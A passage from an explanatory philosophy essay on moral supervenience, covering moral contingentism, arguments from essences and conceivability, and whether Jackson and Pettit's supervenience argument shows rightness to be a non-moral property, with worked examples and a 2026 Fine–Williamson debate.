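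How much a theory can acceptably leave unexplained also depends on the alternatives. McPherson thinks that non-naturalism captures our sense that moral facts are objective and distinctive perhaps better than any other view. People who share Parfit's conviction that badness could no more be a natural property than a river could be a sonnet may reasonably prefer an unexplained necessity to a theory they find incredible. For those who don't share it, the fact that pain and badness always occur together is a reason to suspect that they are not so different. Some non-naturalists, such as Gideon Rosen, avoid the unexplained necessity by denying that the connection between moral and non-moral properties holds in every possible world.

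## Could two cases differ in nothing but their morality?

In 2002 Kit Fine suggested that moral facts depend on non-moral facts by a distinct kind of necessity, weaker than metaphysical necessity. On this view the utilitarian and Kantian worlds might both be possible, even though they match in every non-moral detail and differ in whether the bank manager's embezzlement is wrong.

If two cases could differ only morally, strong supervenience is false. Non-naturalists would no longer have to explain why moral properties can never vary on their own, because sometimes they could. Philosophers call the view that such cases are possible moral contingentism, because it implies that at least some basic moral principles are contingent, meaning true in some possible worlds and false in others.

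### Laws of nature and moral laws

Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, points out that we don't need to ask which possible world a human being is in to say that they couldn't jump ten metres into the air. We take the laws of nature for granted, even if they could have been different and people in some possible worlds do jump that high. Similarly, if something would cause Pete terrible pain, we say that he has a reason to avoid it without first asking which world he lives in. A contingentist thinks that here we are taking our moral principles for granted.

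Gideon Rosen made the idea precise in *What Is Normative Necessity?* (2020). A claim is normatively necessary if it is true and would still have been true however the non-moral facts had been. "The manager embezzled wrongly" is not normatively necessary, because the manager might not have taken the money. "Pain is bad" is, if it would have been true whatever anyone had done or thought, and even if the laws of physics had been different. Moral principles would then hold in a wider range of possible circumstances than the laws of nature do.

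Contingentists can therefore keep a weaker form of supervenience, on which two worlds with the same basic moral principles and the same non-moral facts must have the same moral facts. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, gives the example that if someone else had been exactly like Martin Luther King in every non-moral respect, that person would also have been good. This remains true because, when we ask what would have happened, we consider the worlds most like ours, and those worlds share our moral principles. Contingentists can also keep weak supervenience, because a principle that applies to everything in a world applies in the same way to duplicates within it. This is the explanation that Blackburn demanded.

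Moral philosophers could also keep testing principles against imaginary cases. A counterexample would show that a principle fails under some possible set of non-moral facts, which is enough to refute it.

The comparison with laws of nature is limited, though, because a different law of gravity would have changed how apples fall, whereas a different moral principle would have changed nothing non-moral. Contingentists also still have to answer Bhogal's question of why moral laws always make moral facts depend on non-moral ones. If they didn't, two cases with the same non-moral properties might differ morally even within one world.

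### Rosen's argument from essences

Rosen thinks that non-naturalists have to reject strong supervenience if they accept Fine's theory of necessity, on which every metaphysically necessary truth follows from the essences of things. The argument, which Vogelmann sets out in detail, starts with the complete non-moral descriptions D₁, D₂ and so on of every possible wrong action. If strong supervenience is true, then:

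1. □ ∀x (x is wrong ↔ D₁x ∨ D₂x ∨ …)

By Fine's theory, this must follow from the essences of some things. Assume for simplicity that wrongness is the only moral property. Rosen holds that we can then separate what the essence of wrongness contributes from what the essences of non-moral things contribute. So there must be some non-moral condition φ for which both of these are true:

2. It is part of the essence of wrongness that an action is wrong if and only if it is φ.
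3. It follows from the essences of non-moral things that an action is φ if and only if it fits D₁ or D₂ or …

For a utilitarian, φ might be "produces less happiness than some alternative". But whatever φ is, claim 2 states in non-moral terms what it is to be wrong, and non-naturalists think nobody can do that.

Wrongness is not the only moral property, so perhaps the essences of several moral properties together fix the list, although none does so alone. Rosen replies that this would still be naturalism, because anyone who knew all the essences and all the non-moral facts could work out every moral fact. Vogelmann doubts that non-naturalists have to accept this, but concedes that the distinction between naturalism and non-naturalism would become less clear.

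Non-naturalists have more room to question Fine's theory. Those who believe in brute necessities have already rejected it, since a brute necessity does not follow from anything's essence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a serious drawback, because the theory is among the most powerful accounts of necessity. But the theory's defenders are still working out what an essence can contain. In *The Modal Status of Generative Principles*, Rosen (2025) looks for a version that makes the principles that generate complex things from simple ones necessary, without also allowing bogus principles that would prove the existence of gods. While that question is open, a non-naturalist can reasonably be more confident of supervenience than of the theory that conflicts with it.

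### A duplicate of the trolley case

Hattiangadi argues against supervenience without relying on Fine's theory. Imagine that the driver of a runaway trolley can save five people by turning it, which will kill one. Suppose that turning it is in fact permissible. Hattiangadi's argument, which follows David Chalmers's argument about consciousness, uses four abbreviations:

- **N** describes all the non-moral things and events in our world, including what people think, suffer and promise.
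- **T** adds that nothing exists beyond what N requires.
- **I** marks a particular person, place and time, so that a thinker can locate themselves in the world that N describes.
- **M** is the moral truth that the driver may turn the trolley.

The argument is then:

1. It is conceivable that N, T and I are true and M is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible that N and T are true and M is false.
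3. If supervenience is true, that is not possible.
4. Therefore, supervenience is false.

Hattiangadi calls a scenario conceivable if an ideal reasoner could fill in every detail without ever finding a contradiction. The first step seems plausible because someone who thinks the driver must not turn the trolley may be wrong without being confused about what "permissible" means.

We find it hard to imagine a world in which Hitler did everything he actually did and did nothing wrong. Hattiangadi borrows an explanation from Alison Hills, who thinks that disgust stops us from trying. Many of us also resist imagining the enjoyment of human flesh, although someone could enjoy it. Hills finds it easy to conceive of a low-stakes act, such as a lie told out of kindness, either as permissible or as wrong. Hattiangadi adds that a single harmless exception would refute supervenience, even if the world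 with the innocent Hitler were impossible.

Hattiangadi uses an imagined community, the Evils, to argue that the meaning of moral words does not rule out the duplicate. The Evils speak as we do, except that they call painful things good to some extent and think it permissible to torture anyone who has inconvenienced them. We seem to disagree with them about what is good. But if "pleasure is good" were part of what we mean by "good", the Evils would mean something else by the word, and we would not be disagreeing. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau face the same problem. They think that a set of beliefs must condemn such torture to count as a morality, so on their view the Evils have no moral beliefs for us to dispute.

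### Is everything conceivable possible?

We can conceive of water that is not H₂O, but such water is impossible. Similarly, if turning the trolley is permissible, perhaps it could not have been wrong while all the non-moral facts stayed the same, although nobody can show this by reflection.

Hattiangadi replies that the two cases differ. When we seem to conceive of water without H₂O, we are conceiving of some other liquid that fills the lakes and comes out of the taps, and such a liquid is possible. But according to non-naturalists, "wrong" picks out the same property however the world turns out, rather than whatever fits some non-moral description. Hattiangadi calls such words super-rigid, and thinks "pain" and "pleasure" are super-rigid too. So when we conceive of a world where turning the trolley is wrong, we can't be mistaking some other property for wrongness.

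"Mass" may not be super-rigid, because it may refer to whichever property plays a certain role in physics. If so, the conceivable duplicate might differ from our world in which property plays that role. But it would be very odd if the driver's duty depended on that difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a different objection. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of it being 100 or 110. But they can't make sense of one plutonium atom having 100 protons while another possible one has 110. Likewise, we can suppose that utilitarianism is true or that it is false, but it is much harder to suppose that it is true in our world and false in a world exactly like ours.

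Super-rigidity explains why "wrong" is unlike "water" and "plutonium", but it does not answer the worry behind the example. Hattiangadi's second step assumes that every fully coherent description fits some possible world, and someone who believes in necessary moral principles will deny this. They can model their denial on mathematics. If a mathematical statement can be neither proved nor disproved, even an ideal reasoner might find no contradiction in it or in its negation, although one of the two is false in every possible world. Hattiangadi sets such statements aside because moral truths don't seem similar to them, but non-naturalists often compare morality with mathematics.

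Hattiangadi also argues that non-naturalists cannot defend the necessity of moral principles because they have given up every close connection between the moral and the non-moral. She may be right, but this is the earlier complaint about unexplained necessities, and the duplicate of the trolley case adds little to it.

### How secure is supervenience?

Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, examines the arguments for supervenience and finds that none of them establishes that it is a conceptual truth. One argument is that consistency requires us to give the same verdict in two cases if the same reasons are present in both. Roberts accepts this requirement but denies that the reasons must be non-moral. We might say, for example, that an action is wrong because it is cruel, or that a building is beautiful because its lines are elegant.

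"Cruel" and "elegant" express thick concepts, which combine evaluation with description, whereas "good" and "wrong" express thin ones. "Courageous" is also thick, so it makes no sense to call someone courageous for running away from battle, even if they ought to have run.

A supporter of supervenience will say that cruelty must in turn depend on something non-moral. Roberts answers with a chain of explanations. An action is wrong because it is cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harms an innocent person. The harm is gratuitous because nothing justifies it. It is a harm because a malicious deceit damages the person's welfare, and the person is innocent because they have done nothing wrong. Each explanation uses more evaluative terms, and nothing in our concepts guarantees that the chain will end. Roberts calls this view "irreducible thickness".

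Roberts uses the same idea against McPherson's claim that nothing could be wonderful while matching the Rwandan genocide in every other respect. When we imagine the duplicate, we may be including its cruelty without noticing. Roberts argues that if we removed everything evaluative, what remained might not guarantee an atrocity.

This shows that supervenience is less obviously a matter of meaning than Hare thought, but it is a much weaker reason to believe that supervenience is false. We can hold the killings, the fear, the intentions and the grief fixed in both cases without being able to say which of them make the genocide cruel. Every link in an endless chain of evaluative explanations could still supervene on the non-moral facts, and Roberts agrees that irreducible thickness doesn't entail that supervenience is false. Thick concepts may even make supervenience more plausible. The Stanford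 Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is very hard to believe that Doris could act bravely in one world but not in another with all the same non-moral facts.

Nicholas Sturgeon doubts that any single version of supervenience is both plausible and acceptable to all sides. He believes that the moral supervenes on the natural, but only because he is a naturalist, and he thinks people who reject naturalism are free to reject this too. McPherson has tried to find common ground by including in the base every property except irreducibly moral ones and those whose definitions mention them. Naturalists can accept this version without giving anything up, because they think wrongness itself belongs in the base. Non-naturalists can deny it, as Roberts recommends, but most of them don't, so an argument that begins with supervenience can still be used against them.

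Rosen accepts that denying supervenience sounds absurd, and offers two explanations. Worlds with different moral principles are so remote from ours that our judgements about them may be unreliable, and we may confuse what is normatively impossible with what is impossible altogether. But if the first explanation is right and we can't trust our judgement that a right and a wrong action could never be duplicates, it is unclear why we should trust the judgement that a trolley case like ours could have had a different verdict.

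### Can contingentists keep supervenience?

In *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience* (2025), Matthew Bedke argues that contingentists can accept strong supervenience, although most of them assume they can't. His reason is that any difference in basic moral principles entails a descriptive difference. If he is right, the utilitarian and Kantian worlds can't be descriptively alike.

How much this would help depends on what the descriptive difference is. The two managers take the same money, with the same intentions and the same effects on their clients. If the remaining difference merely reflects the difference in moral principles, the managers could still match in everything that seems to matter while only one of them acts wrongly. People who believe in supervenience because of such cases would probably feel that the thesis, though still true as stated, no longer expressed what had convinced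 them.

### Would love be good only by luck?

James Dreier objects that contingentism leaves too much to luck. On this view, there may be a world otherwise just like this one in which you have the same loving attitudes towards your child, but they are evil or don't matter. It is hard to believe that they are good only by luck.

In *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* (2021), Rosen defends contingentism against Dreier and against objections by Marc Lange. A contingentist can say that luck usually involves something that could easily have gone otherwise. A driver who just misses a pedestrian is lucky because a slightly different turn of the wheel would have been fatal. But nothing anyone might have done would have made love for your child evil, because the principle that makes it good is normatively necessary.

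This makes the luck seem less alarming, but it doesn't explain why our world has the principles it has. Hattiangadi replies that contingent laws of nature have no deeper explanation either, and few people find that troubling. Sidgwick, however, thought we can accept unexplained variation in physics but not in morality. Contingentists have to say he was wrong, and Dreier's example makes that hard to say. It seems merely a curious fact that gravity might have been weaker for no reason, but it is hard to see why we should object so strongly to cruelty if it might have been fine for no reason.

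### Two kinds of coincidence

Vogelmann thinks that contingentism also commits non-naturalists to a miracle. Persons might never have existed, and if moral principles are contingent, persons might have existed without having any value. Yet persons exist, and the principles give them value. Non-natural facts have no effects, so they can't have brought persons into existence, and they don't depend on our attitudes, so we can't have made the principles give us value. Vogelmann compares accepting this coincidence to believing that human beings suddenly appeared on Earth, fully formed, and happened to find everything they needed there.

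The comparison is less damaging than it looks. We know roughly what human bodies require and how few planets could provide it, so we can see how unlikely the match would have been. Nobody can tell how likely it was that moral principles would value persons, so it is hard to say how surprised we should be that they do.

A different coincidence is the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth. Sharon Street argues that evolution would have given us much the same moral convictions whatever the moral truth was, so we would need extraordinary luck to be right if that truth doesn't depend on us. In an earlier paper, Bedke reached a similar conclusion on the grounds that our beliefs have physical causes and non-natural facts cause nothing. Neither argument depends on moral principles being contingent, so non-naturalists who think these principles are necessary still have to answer both.

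Contingentism does make the problem more vivid. In the Kantian duplicate of a utilitarian world, people have the same brains, read the same books and find the same arguments convincing. If the utilitarians in our world are right, their duplicates are wrong, and neither group can tell from experience or reasoning which world it lives in. Hattiangadi suggests that we know moral principles from the armchair by letting background knowledge guide our imagination, which is also how we know what would happen if a rock rolled down a hill. But both groups have the same background beliefs and imagination, so this cannot explain why only one group gets the principles right.

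If moral principles are necessary, no two cases can differ only in their morality, but that doesn't show that we know the principles. Someone who correctly guesses the answer to a sum is right by luck, even though the answer couldn't have been different. So both sides need an account of moral knowledge, but contingentists also have to explain how we know which of several possible moralities is true.

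In *Standing up for supervenience* (2023), Bart Streumer argues that denying supervenience has far less plausible consequences than denying key premises of the arguments against it. That seems right about Rosen's and Hattiangadi's arguments, since it is easier to doubt Fine's theory of necessity, or the step from what is conceivable to what is possible, than to believe that love for a child might have been evil with everything else the same. But Streumer defends supervenience in order to use it against irreducible moral properties, and non-naturalists who accept supervenience still have to resist his argument from it.

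## Does supervenience show that rightness is a non-moral property?

Non-naturalists who accept supervenience have to explain why moral properties never vary without a non-moral difference. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think there is nothing to explain, because rightness is very probably a non-moral property. They argue that for any moral word, we could in principle construct a non-moral description that fits exactly the same things in every possible world. They also hold that any two expressions that fit exactly the same things in every possible world ascribe the same property.

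Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, apply the first step to the whole sentence "Somebody does the right thing". They form a second sentence by joining with "or" the complete non-moral descriptions of all the worlds in which the first is true. Every world where somebody does the right thing fits one of these descriptions and, by supervenience, somebody does the right thing in every world that fits one of them. The two sentences are therefore true in exactly the same worlds. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson applies the same reasoning to words such as "right". This produces the list that Dancy thought useless as a set of moral principles, but Jackson only needs it to fit all the right acts and nothing else.

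A non-moral phrase can refer to a moral property without showing that the property is non-moral. "The property Moore discusses most in his first book" contains no moral words and refers to goodness, but nobody would infer that goodness is non-moral. Jackson and Pettit claim that some non-moral predicate ascribes goodness to things, just as "is good" does.

### Eight kinds of act

Nobody could write out the real list, but we can carry out the first step on a small scale. Suppose acts differ only in whether they help someone, whether they deceive someone, and whether they take place in an emergency. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of act. The table shows which are right under two imaginary moral codes. Under the first, helping is right unless it involves deceiving someone outside an emergency.

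| Kind | Helps | Deceives | Emergency | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | right | right |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | not right | not right |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | right | not right |
| 4 | yes | no | no | right | right |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | not right | not right |
| 6 | no | yes | no | not right | right |
| 7 | no | no | yes | not right | right |
| 8 | no | no | no | not right | not right |

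Under the first code, an act is right if and only if it is of kind 1, 3 or 4. Kinds 3 and 4 differ only in whether there is an emergency, so we can replace both entries with "helps and does not deceive". Kinds 1 and 3 differ only in whether the act deceives, so we can replace them with "helps in an emergency". The list then shortens to "helps, and either does not deceive or is done in an emergency". Someone could learn and apply this rule without using any moral words.

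We can also write the second code as a list, of kinds 1, 4, 6 and 7. No two of these differ in just one feature, so we can't leave a feature out of any entry. We can still describe this code briefly by saying that the right acts are those with an odd number of the three features. But with twenty features there would be 1,048,576 kinds of act, and nearly all the possible codes would have no description much shorter than a list of a million verdicts.

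Both codes satisfy supervenience, since each gives one verdict for each kind of act. So do the other 254 codes that we could write in a table of this size. The first step of the argument works equally well for all of them, so it shows only that we can list the right kinds of act, not that they share a pattern. Jackson and Pettit believe that right acts also share a pattern, but they rely on the argument from learning to show this.

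### Does the list always exist?

Jackson's supervenience claim compares whole worlds, but rightness belongs to individual acts. In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) objects that the claim is therefore too weak to provide a non-moral description that fits all and only the right acts. Stronger supervenience claims would provide one, but he considers them more dubious.

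Imagine a perfectly symmetrical world in which two people, one in each half, perform exactly similar acts in exactly similar circumstances. Suppose one act is right and the other is wrong, and the same is true in every world with the same non-moral pattern. Worlds that match non-morally then match morally too, because each contains one right act and one wrong act. But any non-moral description that fits the right act also fits the wrong one, so we can't list the right acts in non-moral terms.

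Strong supervenience excludes this world because it requires exact duplicates to be morally alike, even if they are in different possible worlds. Suikkanen accepts Williamson's correction and restates Jackson's argument using strong supervenience, which seems a fair repair. To resist it, a non-naturalist would have to say that two acts might differ only in rightness, which the case of the two bank managers makes hard to believe.

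Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, finds a less obvious gap. He starts from a version of global supervenience that already excludes the symmetrical world, and argues that we can construct the list only if there is a limit to the size of possible worlds. We can allow an "or" to join infinitely many descriptions if they form a set, but some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. If possible worlds can contain any number of things, including any infinite number, there are too many descriptions of worlds to form a set, so no "or" can join them all. Strong supervenience faces the same problem if each entry on the list has to describe the whole world around an act.

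Leuenberger gives two reasons to think there is no limit on how many things there could be. First, if something could exist, it seems that any number of duplicates of it could exist, and stopping at a particular number would be arbitrary. Second, a limit would make it a necessary truth that there are fewer than a certain number of things, but we could hardly discover this by reflection. The usual examples of necessary truths that we can't discover by reflection contain names or words like "water", and this one would not.

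If Leuenberger is right, the first step isn't simply a matter of logic. But it would be surprising if the nature of rightness depended on the size of the largest possible worlds. If something like the first code were correct, one short description would cover worlds of every size. And if non-naturalists can avoid the argument only because of unimaginably large worlds, it still applies to all the others.

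### Does the list ascribe a non-moral property?

Some philosophers doubt that a predicate made of endless alternatives ascribes any property. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, shares this doubt but grants for the sake of argument that such a predicate does ascribe one. He mainly objects that the property would not be non-moral. He proposes that a property belongs to a level, such as the physical or the psychological, only if we can pick it out with that level's resources. Physicists can pick out electrons by their mass and charge, but nobody could list the right acts without first knowing which acts are right. Adding the finished list to our non-moral vocabulary would trivialize the claim that rightness is non-moral, since we could do the same for any property.

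The way we draw up a description may not affect what it describes. We used the verdicts in the table to work out that the first code permits helpful acts that either involve no deception or are done in an emergency. But nothing about that description is itself moral, and someone with no interest in morality could use it to sort acts.

Majors's second version of the principle is harder to answer. It says that things that share a property must have something in common that is visible from the relevant level. Under the first code, right acts have something non-moral in common that we can easily state, but under a code with a million unrelated entries, they might have nothing in common except that they are right. So whether right acts share a non-moral pattern matters for this objection, and supervenience doesn't settle it. Suikkanen makes a similar point about non-naturalists who say that rightness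 is unified and the list is not. If utilitarianism is true, the acts on the list all maximise happiness, and the list is a very long way of picking out one simple property.

Majors also argues that Jackson's reasoning proves too much. Many philosophers think that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them. Their view may be wrong, but it is surely coherent, which it would not be if supervenience guaranteed identity. Jackson has a reasonable answer. Most physicalists admit that a world physically just like ours could also contain ghosts with minds. Mental supervenience therefore holds only with restrictions, and a physical description can't capture every possible mental difference. Moral supervenience needs no such restriction, because the non-moral base includes ghosts and their suffering.

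### Equilateral and equiangular triangles

Suppose some non-moral predicate applies to all and only the right acts in every possible world. Jackson and Pettit admit this doesn't prove that the predicate ascribes rightness, but they think it makes a very strong case. They point out that few people believe water and H₂O are distinct kinds, although it took empirical research to discover that the two always go together.

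The standard counterexample comes from geometry. A triangle on a flat surface has sides of equal length if and only if it has angles of equal size. Yet being equilateral and being equiangular seem to be two properties, one about sides and the other about angles. Majors thinks this is the natural view and that Jackson has given no reason to abandon it. Jackson and Pettit reply that there are two concepts here but only one property. If a property is a way for things to be, then being equilateral and being equiangular are the same way for a triangle to be, which we can think of in terms of sides or angles.

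Having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties, since a long, thin rectangle has equal angles but unequal sides. It doesn't follow that being a triangle with equal sides and being a triangle with equal angles are different properties, so the example is compatible with both views.

Suikkanen describes a more elaborate attempt by Elliott Sober, who imagines two machines. One detects closed figures with straight sides, however many angles they have. The other detects anything with three angles, whether or not it is closed or has straight sides. A triangle sets off both machines. Sober thinks it sets off the first because it is a closed, straight-sided figure with three sides, and the second because it is a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles. If so, these two properties have different effects and can't be identical. But the first machine may be responding only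 to the figure's being closed and straight-sided, and the second only to its having three angles, and everyone agrees that those simpler properties are distinct.

In *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism*, Clarke uses the appeal to causes to argue against Sober's conclusion. He argues that if causes make a difference to their effects, and a property's causal powers make it the property it is, then properties that go together in every possible world must be identical. This need not worry non-naturalists, because many of them think that moral properties have no effects, and so already reject the idea that a property's causal powers make it the property it is.

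Both sides can point to strange consequences of the other's view. If properties with the same possible instances are always identical, there is only one property that everything must have, so being identical to oneself is the same property as being such that 7 is prime. Jackson and Bart Streumer worry that if such properties can be distinct, there will be far too many of them, since we can invent endlessly many predicates that fit the same things. Suikkanen answers that non-naturalists can treat some of these predicates as ascribing the same property and others as ascribing different ones. But then they have to say when there is an extra moral property. He suggests that there is one only when everything on a list has features that matter morally in a unified way. For example, it matters morally that an act saves somebody, but not that it lasts 28 seconds. In *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*,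 Moberger (2019) defends, against Streumer, the objection that always identifying properties with the same possible instances has strange consequences, and argues that naturalists should reject this criterion of identity too.

### Does rightness have properties that the list lacks?

Suikkanen tries to break the deadlock with Leibniz's law, according to which identical things share all their properties. If rightness has some property of its own that being on the list lacks, they are distinct, however perfectly they go together. Non-naturalists suggest three such differences:

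- **Knowledge.** Once we know a few relevant facts about an act, we can tell by reflection that it is right. To tell that it is on the list, we would have to investigate its entire world.
- **Dependence.** Only some of an act's features make it right, but every feature counts equally towards its matching an entry on the list.
- **Normativity.** It is part of the nature of rightness to bear on what we should do, whereas a non-moral property bears on this only because of some further fact.

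Streumer suggested to Suikkanen that these are differences between concepts. This is a good reply to the first difference, because we can tell that a glass contains water without doing any chemistry, but it still contains H₂O. It is less convincing as a reply to the second, because when we say that a rescue is right because it saves a life, we seem to be talking about the rescue and not about our concepts. The third is hard to assess until someone explains what normativity is. Suikkanen warns that if being normative just means not being natural, the non-naturalist is assuming what is in dispute.

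But he thinks Jackson faces the same charge. If Jackson assumes that rightness is identical to a property that always accompanies it, he assumes that non-naturalists are wrong about these differences. If he has separate arguments that non-naturalists are wrong about them, he doesn't need this argument.

Suikkanen allows one exception. Suppose a property is just a function from each possible world to the set of things that have the property there. Rightness and being on the list would then be the same function. But any random choice of objects from each world would also count as a property. This is less of a problem for Jackson than for most people, because he already counts endless lists as ascribing properties. More generally, a principle doesn't beg the question merely because one side rejects a consequence of it. If it has good support in logic or mathematics, non-naturalists can't dismiss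 it just because they have already decided that rightness is an exception.

### Properties that do no work

Brown (2011), in *A New and Improved Supervenience Argument for Ethical Descriptivism*, notices that Jackson begins and ends with claims about the world but gets from one to the other by talking about predicates. Campbell Brown's own version needs no list. He calls a property redundant if we could distinguish all the same possibilities without it. Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument*, sets the argument out as follows:

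1. Moral properties supervene on non-moral ones.
2. If so, any moral properties that are not themselves non-moral are redundant.
3. No properties are redundant.
4. Therefore, all moral properties are non-moral properties.

The table of eight kinds illustrates the second premise. If we cross out the first code's verdicts, we can still tell all eight kinds apart. If we cross out the deception column instead, kinds 1 and 3 look the same, because both help in an emergency and both are right. Brown defends the third premise with Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not believe in more things than we need. He later restricts it to simple properties, because anyone who believes in redness and squareness can believe in being both red and square without believing in anything further.

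Wielenberg objects that the third premise would settle other large questions far too quickly. Suppose there is a God who necessarily believes all and only truths. Being true and being believed by God would then always go together, so each would be redundant. If there are no redundant properties, one of these two does not exist. Wielenberg thinks this would refute theism much too easily. He thinks the premise would also refute too easily Colin McGinn's view that brain states necessitate conscious experiences that are distinct from them.

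Brown (2012), in *Still No Redundant Properties*, answers that theists could instead hold that "true" and "believed by God" ascribe a single property, or that one of the phrases ascribes no property at all. This is a good defence against the charge about God, but it doesn't help McGinn, who would have to give up his view.

Wielenberg also objects that we can have reasons to believe in a property that have nothing to do with telling possibilities apart. Michael Huemer thinks we simply see that some events are good, and David Enoch thinks we can't deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are irreducibly normative facts. Brown accepts that such reasons exist but thinks the case for parsimony outweighs them. Some people feel the presence of dead relatives, for example, but we can explain the feeling without believing in ghosts. This answers Huemer better than Enoch, who argues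 that we can't do without moral properties when we decide how to act, not that they explain a feeling. If Enoch is right, we need these properties even though they are redundant in Brown's sense.

The second code raises a different problem, because under it we can work out whether an act deceives from whether it helps, whether there is an emergency and whether the act is right. Deception is therefore just as redundant as rightness, and Brown's test gives no reason to give up one rather than the other. We would naturally keep deception, since we think that whether an act deceives partly explains whether it is right, and not the other way round. But this is a judgement about explanation, and Brown's test concerns only which possibilities we can tell apart.

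### Can the argument do without supervenience?

Streumer extends Jackson's argument from moral properties to all normative ones. Streumer (2011), in *Are normative properties descriptive properties?*, combines it with an argument that these properties can't be descriptive either, as part of a case for error theory. He has since offered a second argument for the identity claim that isn't meant to use supervenience at all. Elson (2019), in *Can Streumer Simply Avoid Supervenience?*, explains how it works:

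1. Suppose that utilitarianism is correct, so that necessarily an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness.
2. "Right" and "maximises happiness" then fit the same acts in every possible world, so they ascribe the same property.
3. Whether moral properties are identical to non-moral ones can't depend on which moral theory is correct.
4. So moral properties are identical to non-moral ones even if utilitarianism is false.

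Elson replies that the word "necessarily" reintroduces supervenience. If the right acts in every possible world are exactly those that maximise happiness, then two worlds with the same non-moral facts must contain the same right acts. Without "necessarily", utilitarianism would be a claim only about the actual world, and the second premise would not follow.

Elson also describes a bizarre moral theory on which every logically possible distribution of rightness occurs in some world. On this theory, Streumer might act rightly in buying a cup of coffee, while his exact duplicate in another world acts wrongly in doing the same. No non-moral property would then belong to exactly the right acts in every world. If we started from this theory instead of utilitarianism, the third premise would lead us to the opposite conclusion, that whichever theory is correct, rightness is not a non-moral property.

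Anyone who accepts the second step of Jackson's argument can't separate the question of which acts are right from the question of what rightness is, because by that step a theory that specifies which acts are right in every possible world also specifies which property rightness is. The third premise sounds plausible because we usually think of moral theories as being about the first question, which seems different from the second. Elson concludes that Streumer can rely only on a weaker premise, that the identity can't depend merely on which things are right in our world. This weaker premise is not enough to generalise from utilitarianism to other theories.

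### If there is one property, is it non-moral?

In *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction* (2018), Philip Stratton-Lake is willing to grant that "right" and the endless list ascribe a single property, but he denies that this would make the property non-moral. Learning that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name one planet does not tell us what kind of thing the planet is. We did learn about water's nature when we learned that it is H₂O, but chemists found this out by studying water, not by inventing a predicate that happened to fit the same stuff. He thinks we could call rightness non-moral only after finding some non-moral way in which all right acts are alike.

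The comparison with names isn't perfect, since the list describes acts in complete detail and "Phosphorus" doesn't describe anything. But he is right that identity is symmetric. If rightness and being on the list are the same property, we have as much reason to call that property moral as to call it non-moral.

Timothy Williamson accepts the second step of Jackson's argument but rejects the usual conclusion. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he argues that we should treat moral language like any other language unless we have a good reason not to. On the standard theory of meaning, predicates that apply to the same things in every possible world ascribe the same property. So if torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, "tortures children for fun" and "wrongly tortures children for fun" ascribe the same property. Only the second phrase contains a moral word, but this is a difference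 between the phrases. Williamson thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the property itself is moral or non-moral, so he does not regard the identity as a reduction of the moral to the non-moral.

### Does reality contain finer distinctions than possible worlds?

Williamson's view is part of a wider dispute between intensionalists and hyperintensionalists. Intensionalists think that if two properties belong to the same things in every possible world, they are one property. Hyperintensionalists think such properties can still be distinct. Williamson and Kit Fine debated the question in Oxford in March 2026, and the transcript in *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (Fine and Williamson 2026) includes an exchange about morality.

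Williamson mainly argues that intensionalism is simple, consistent and successful. Probability theorists use essentially the same mathematical structure, with "outcomes" in place of worlds. Theories that draw extremely fine distinctions lead to a paradox unless their defenders add restrictions. Williamson also thinks that many of the apparent distinctions come from our words. "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same plant, with the same meaning, so "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" and "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" must be both true or both false. Yet the first sounds like a good explanation and the second like a bad one. He suggests that we judge a "because" sentence by how helpful it would be as an answer to a question, which can depend on the choice of words.

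This is a problem for non-naturalists who rely on dependence to distinguish rightness from the list. They think a rescue is right because it saves a life, but deny that it is on the list because it saves a life. If Williamson is right, the claim they deny may sound wrong only because it is an unhelpful way of making the same point.

Fine answers that we can often remove the influence of words by talking directly about the things in question. Furze and gorse are the same plant, so when we consider the plant itself, it no longer seems right to say that furze is as prickly as gorse because it is gorse. Fine is happy to give up that explanation. But it still seems correct that the proposition that it is raining is true because it is raining, and not the reverse, although the two hold in exactly the same possible worlds.

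The same treatment probably doesn't help the non-naturalist. We can consider the property that the list ascribes, without thinking of it as a list, and ask whether the rescue has that property because it saves a life. If the property is rightness, the answer is yes, and if it isn't, the answer may be no. We need to know whether the property is rightness before we can answer, so our judgement about the case can't show that they are distinct.

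Fine also has a contingentist's reason for resisting the identity. He thinks the wrongness of torturing babies for fun is only normatively necessary, so he would not identify the properties that Williamson identifies even if he were an intensionalist about metaphysical necessity. He is therefore objecting to the first step of Jackson's argument, whereas non-naturalists who accept supervenience have to reject the second.

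Williamson and Fine also disagree about method. Williamson is suspicious of apparent counterexamples to a simple theory that has worked well elsewhere, whereas Fine prefers to begin with judgements about particular cases. On Williamson's approach, we should accept the result about triangles for the sake of the theory. But the theory also implies that if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, then the fact that it is wrong is the same as the fact that 7 is prime. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". We explain why torture is wrong by mentioning the suffering it causes, and nobody would mention suffering to explain why 7 is prime. Williamson can say that this is another difference in how we use words, but that is much harder to believe here than it was with furze and gorse.

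If Fine is right that reality contains finer distinctions than possible worlds can capture, the second step fails and supervenience doesn't show that rightness is a non-moral property. Non-naturalists can then still say that rightness is a further property, although they have to explain why it never varies on its own. If Williamson is right and supervenience holds, that problem disappears because there is only one property. Moore would then have been wrong to think that goodness differs from everything that non-moral words can ascribe. But a reductive realist who wants to know which non-moral property rightness is would have only the endless list as an answer, and under a code like the second one, there might be no better answer to find.

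## If rightness is a non-moral pattern, which pattern is it?

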